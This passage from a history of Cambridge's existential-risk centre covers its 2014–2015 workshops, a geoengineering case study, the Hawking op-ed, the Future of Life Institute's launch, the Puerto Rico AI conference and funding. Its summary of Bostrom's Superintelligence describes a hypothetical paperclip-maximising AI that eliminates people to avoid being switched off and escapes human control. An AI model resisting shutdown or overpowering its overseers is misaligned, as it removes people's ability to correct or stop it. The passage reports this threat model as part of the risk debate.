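According to Hebden, two more workshops followed. One was a British Foreign Office event on managing risk in biotechnology, to which the Science and Innovation Network invited CSER's academics and some of the Berlin participants. Volkswagen hosted the other, on flu transmission research, in December. Price judged the Berlin workshop and the biotechnology event great successes because they brought British and German scientists and policy researchers closer together. He did not mention any change in either government's policy.

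### A case study for the British government

In November 2014 the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport, published his first annual report, on innovation and risk. The chapter by Beckstead and Ord appeared in a companion volume of evidence and included a one-page case study of geoengineering by Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Their examples were adding iron to the oceans so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide, and sulphate aerosols, the cooling method in one of the failed funding bids.

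Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh used the example to explain why existential risks are hard for policymakers:

1. The technology could do a lot of good, but it comes with a small chance of catastrophe that is difficult to estimate.
2. It affects the whole planet, so there is no second place to fall back on if it goes wrong. They thought that synthetic biology and AI were also unlikely to stay within one country.
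3. Stopping may be dangerous. If a country suddenly ended a sulphate programme, temperatures might jump.
4. Once the technology is available, doing nothing is also a decision with long-term consequences.
5. One country, or even one rich person, could act alone.

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that geoengineering differs from other cases on the fourth point, since the world can leave it unused, at least for now. Other technologies bring quick benefits and profits, so companies have strong reasons to develop them. They argued that the task with those technologies is to steer development so that catastrophe is less likely. They did not recommend a particular law or institution for doing so.

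The government's response was mixed. In the main report, *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) urged caution about the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology might have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. They wrote that humans had opened that box when they discovered fire. They nevertheless accepted that governments must constantly scan the horizon for such dangers, and cited Beckstead and Ord on the difficulty. They also used geoengineering as their example of a decision that needs international agreement, without crediting the case study. None of their formal recommendations mentions existential risk, and they described the case studies as their writers' personal views.

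### Did any of this change policy?

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in April 2014 that CSER's founders and advisers were already having "a substantial impact" through advice to policymakers, workshops and lectures. He gave no example of a decision CSER had changed. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a policy brief he wrote with Beckstead, Bostrom and others, listed him under both CSER and FHI. FHI counted the brief among its achievements because officials had received it well and shared it within the British government. That is evidence that officials read it, but they may not have acted on it.

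When the University of Cambridge described CSER's influence since 2014 for the national research assessment of 2021, it had a strong reason to look for firmer results, but it did not mention the February lecture, the Berlin workshop or the geoengineering case study. The university had little space and had to connect each claim to published research, so the omission does not prove that these activities had no effect. But it suggests that nobody could point to a policy they had changed.

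The university claimed one success from 2014. In May, Dasgupta helped to organise a workshop at the Vatican with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and afterwards he encouraged the Pope to speak about climate change. The workshop led to a report in April 2015, which the university says partly informed *Laudato si'*, the Pope's letter on the environment, a month later. This claim is more specific than any about Berlin, but the influence is harder to credit to CSER because it probably owed more to Dasgupta's own standing as an economist.

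## Did the 2014 debate about superintelligent AI help CSER?

Between April 2014 and January 2015, a newspaper article, a new institute, a book and a conference brought the possible dangers of superintelligence to a much wider audience. People connected with CSER were involved in all four. The attention probably helped CSER raise money in 2015, but only one of its grants is clearly linked to that attention.

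### The op-ed

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an opinion article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel prize-winning physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Huffington Post had carried an earlier version in April. Prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about superhuman AI that was then in cinemas, the scientists warned readers against dismissing the idea as science fiction.

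Their argument began with recent progress, such as self-driving cars and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and they expected far more in the coming decades. Since human intelligence had produced everything that civilisation has to offer, machines that magnified it might help end war, disease and poverty. The dangers would come in stages, first from weapons that choose their own targets, then from economic upheaval, and later from machines more intelligent than people.

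For the last stage, the writers relied on the claims that physics does not rule out arrangements of matter that compute better than human brains, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had realised in 1965. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

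The claim about physics shows only that such machines are possible. The writers gave no date or probability, but they were asking for more research, which can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. They compared the world's response to AI with hearing from a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, and replying that we'll leave the lights on.

They complained that little serious research was going on outside a few non-profit institutes, and named CSER, FHI, FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's institute in California. This was generous to CSER, which had no researchers, and to FLI, which had not yet held its launch. The earlier version, which Wei quoted on 22 April in *We should take Skynet seriously*, misnamed CSER as the "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk".

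The biographical notes below the Independent article did not mention the writers' ties to these institutes. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge pointed out five days later. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* also introduced the three as CSER advisers. Tegmark was a founder of FLI, and Wilczek was on its board by the time it launched. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) guessed that Tegmark had started the project and written the text, because it closely resembled something Tegmark had published before. If so, Tegmark was promoting FLI to newspaper readers a few weeks before it opened.

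### The Future of Life Institute

FLI held its launch at MIT on 24 May. Its five founders were Tegmark, Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. All five still sit on its board, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*.

The actor Alan Alda chaired the evening's panel discussion. According to Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014), George Church, who also advised CSER, covered synthetic biology, and the geneticist Ting Wu covered personal genetics. Andrew McAfee spoke about technology and the economy, Wilczek about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn about AI in the long term. CSER had a similar mix of biology and AI. Its *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) welcomed the institute as a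 potentially important voice and noted that Tallinn had helped found it.

CSER could not properly begin until it had won large grants to employ academics. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not need a salaried research team for its early work, which was to bring people together and, from 2015, to distribute research grants. FLI says volunteers ran it at first, with Krakovna coordinating them. It held an international conference little more than seven months after its launch.

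### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in the summer of 2014. He had begun about five years earlier with a book on several existential risks, but the chapter on AI grew until it needed a book of its own. The journalist James Pallister describes this in an article on the Oxford Martin School website, which also sets out the main argument:

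1. AI could reach human level within this century.
2. Machines at that level could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human abilities far behind.
3. People would then depend on the machines. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their future now depends more on humans than on gorillas.
4. There is no reason to expect such machines to have human-friendly goals by default. Building a powerful AI is much easier than building one that respects what people value.
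5. People may get only one attempt, because a superintelligence would be too sophisticated for them to control afterwards. They therefore have to solve the problem of its goals in advance.

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might get rid of people because it predicts that they will switch it off once they have enough paperclips, or because it could make more from the material in their bodies. The obvious remedy is to tell the machine to achieve its goal without doing anything else drastic, but nobody knew how to specify that. Daniel Dewey, a software engineer at Google, became so absorbed in this problem that he left his job and joined FHI to work on it.

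The philosopher John Searle rejected the fourth step when he reviewed the book for the New York Review of Books in October 2014. He argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them and have no beliefs or desires, so the idea that they might set out to destroy humanity is unrealistic. One reply is that the paperclip machine only has to choose the actions that lead to the most paperclips, which it could do without desires in Searle's sense, just as a chess program can beat people without wanting to win. Price had made the same argument in his 2013 essay.

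The timing was harder to defend because experts disagreed about it. In *Apocalypse soon*, a New Statesman article that the New Republic republished, McBain (2014) reported that Bostrom told a full auditorium at the book's London launch that AI experts agreed on human-level machines within 50 years. The following spring, Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that some leading developers expected them in 30 to 40 years, but others thought they might take as long as 300. A long delay would make the problem less urgent without making a superintelligence any easier to control.

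According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman now readily cited the book as a guide to the questions people should ask about AI. The statement MIRI quotes from Gates only weakly supports this, because he shares Musk's concern about superintelligence but does not mention the book. In the summer of 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also held a panel on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015) lists two other AI researchers and ITIF's president as the remaining panelists.

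Bostrom told Pallister that probably only about six people in the world were working on the problem, and that the "crackpot factor" had kept academics away for a long time. Price had feared the same thing when he chose CSER's advisers.

### What the newspapers wrote about CSER

CSER itself received more press attention that summer. The Guardian's *The scientific A-Team saving the world from killer viruses, rogue AI* (2014), published by the beginning of September, joked that the founders did not look like film superheroes but "may be all that stands between us and global catastrophe".

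Somebody from CSER expressed disappointment with a Guardian article about the centre in a LessWrong discussion, *Article in the Guardian about CSER*. This person said that the centre had trusted the newspaper and been encouraged when the journalist asked for background reading, but that the journalist turned out to dislike technology because of social media's effects on society, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. Another commenter called the coverage by far the most positive and least sensational they had seen from an outsider.

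This kind of publicity was not new, as newspapers had known since 2012 that famous scientists and the end of the world made a good story. The Independent, for example, had asked in the headline of an earlier article, *Stephen Hawking's on the team*, why Bruce Willis, the star of an asteroid disaster film, was missing from the line-up.

McBain's profile is more useful on the question of money. She reported on 25 September, nearly five months after the op-ed and after Bostrom's book had come out, that CSER and FHI were both funded by donations from individual philanthropists. She was probably wrong about FHI, since Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Beckstead in April that more than 80 per cent of its funding came from industry and academic funders, but her account fits what he had said about CSER. Price and his colleagues hoped to find money for "a couple of postdoctoral positions in the next year or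 so", so the publicity had not yet paid for any researchers.

Tallinn was still a major funder of the field. He estimated that he had given "a couple of million dollars" to eight groups in the United States and Britain, including $800,000 in 2014. Price told McBain that part of CSER's role was to act as "a kind of virus", spreading concern about existential risk into other academic disciplines. He was very confident that the work would make a small difference, but not that it would make a big one.

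### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits Tallinn, FLI and CSER with "funding and organizational support", but does not specify what each contributed. CSER had so little money that it probably contributed more organizational support than funding.

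The organisers wanted the people building AI to talk frankly with those who worried about it. They kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. The scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, along with Russell, Tegmark and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Superintelligence was only part of the programme, which also covered the economy, the law and when human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh attended for CSER.

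Nate Soares, who soon became MIRI's executive director, later wrote that he had expected to spend the conference answering objections but found quickly growing agreement that the problem needed work. The participants produced an open letter and a list of research priorities, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants. Soares called the conference the turning point for the whole subject. He was introducing a fundraising drive at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise the momentum, but the letter and Musk's gift were real.

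The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, lists Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, a potential funder. The organisation later added money to the grants programme.

### The same people throughout

Most of the main figures in these events already had some connection with CSER. The dates below show when each adviser is first known to have held the role, though some may have joined earlier.

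| Person | Role at CSER | Part in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Founder, 2012 | Co-founded FLI; spoke at its launch and in Puerto Rico |
| Stephen Hawking | Adviser by August 2013 | Co-wrote the op-ed |
| George Church | Adviser by August 2013 | Joined FLI's board; spoke at its launch |
| Max Tegmark | Adviser by May 2014 | Co-wrote the op-ed; co-founded FLI; helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference |
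| Stuart Russell | Adviser by May 2014 | Co-wrote the op-ed; helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and spoke there |
| Nick Bostrom | Adviser by September 2014 | Wrote *Superintelligence*; spoke in Puerto Rico |
| Elon Musk | Adviser by September 2014 | Spoke in Puerto Rico; gave $10 million for grants |

Wilczek was the only one of the op-ed's writers with no known post at CSER, but the Future of Humanity Institute named him as a board member of FLI in its notice of the launch.

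This overlap makes the debate's effect on CSER hard to measure. CSER's supporters were helping to create the publicity, and some of them might have found the centre money or contacts even without it.

### Did the attention bring in money?

The op-ed in the Independent could not have brought in the money CSER had in the spring of 2014, because Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Beckstead about that money a week before the op-ed appeared. CSER's £1.5 million application to a foundation was due in late May, so it could have cited the op-ed, but the book was not yet out. A decision was expected in November, which gave the foundation's assessors time to read both. The outcome of the application is unknown, and CSER's known grants all date from 2015.

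CSER might also have won those grants without the debate. Reviewers had ranked two of its earlier bids highly before the op-ed appeared. It advertised its first research posts in March 2015, only eleven weeks after the Puerto Rico conference. Funders often take months to decide, so CSER had probably applied for at least some of that money in 2014.

There is little evidence from CSER's largest funder that the debate helped. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of the project calls it a response to the concern of "many distinguished scientists" about technologies such as AI and biotechnology. That would fit the op-ed, but also Rees's warnings about biology. The description refers to the researchers as "we", so CSER probably wrote it. It shows how the centre presented its case in 2015, but not necessarily what persuaded the foundation.

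The Leverhulme grant for a separate AI centre is stronger evidence that the debate helped. In *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the new centre built on the "Puerto Rico Agenda", and credited Musk with "massively boosting this field". The press release quoted Russell calling human-level AI "the biggest event in human history", a phrase from the op-ed. The applicants were clearly drawing on the debate by the time they announced the award.

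The funder gave no sign that the debate had influenced its choice. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) announced the centre as one of four it would fund; the others would study forensic science, new materials and ways to limit climate change. The trust had asked for bold research in any discipline, and its director's note on the awards did not mention the op-ed, the book or public concern about AI.

FLI's grant is the one most clearly connected to the debate. Musk gave FLI $10 million after the Puerto Rico conference, which CSER had supported, and FLI used the money for a grants programme on AI safety. FLI's *Our history* calls it the world's first peer-reviewed programme of this kind. One of the grants paid for the AI policy centre that CSER shared with Oxford. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the centre, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). Without the conference,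 CSER would probably have had no such programme to apply to. Tallinn had also helped to found both FLI and CSER, and Musk advised CSER.

Price thought that CSER had helped the debate as well. He told Hebden in April 2015 that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". The claim that AI risk had become more mainstream is well supported. Hebden noted that the founders of DeepMind and the team behind IBM's Watson, the computer that had won *Jeopardy!*, had also recently voiced concerns. But Price had an interest in crediting CSER, since he had founded the centre and it was still raising money.

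Other groups made similar claims. FHI told Beckstead that its work had helped make existential risk a legitimate subject and had led to Russell's active involvement. MIRI traced much of the progress to early meetings and blogs. All of them could be partly right, and none offered a way to separate its own influence from the others'.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was more modest about CSER's public role. In *New positions and recent hires* (2015), he called the centre in some ways "the quietest of the existential risk organisations of late". Besides its events and grant applications, he mentioned "some behind-the scenes involvement with various projects". CSER's support for the Puerto Rico conference is the best-documented example of this, and the best evidence for Price's claim.
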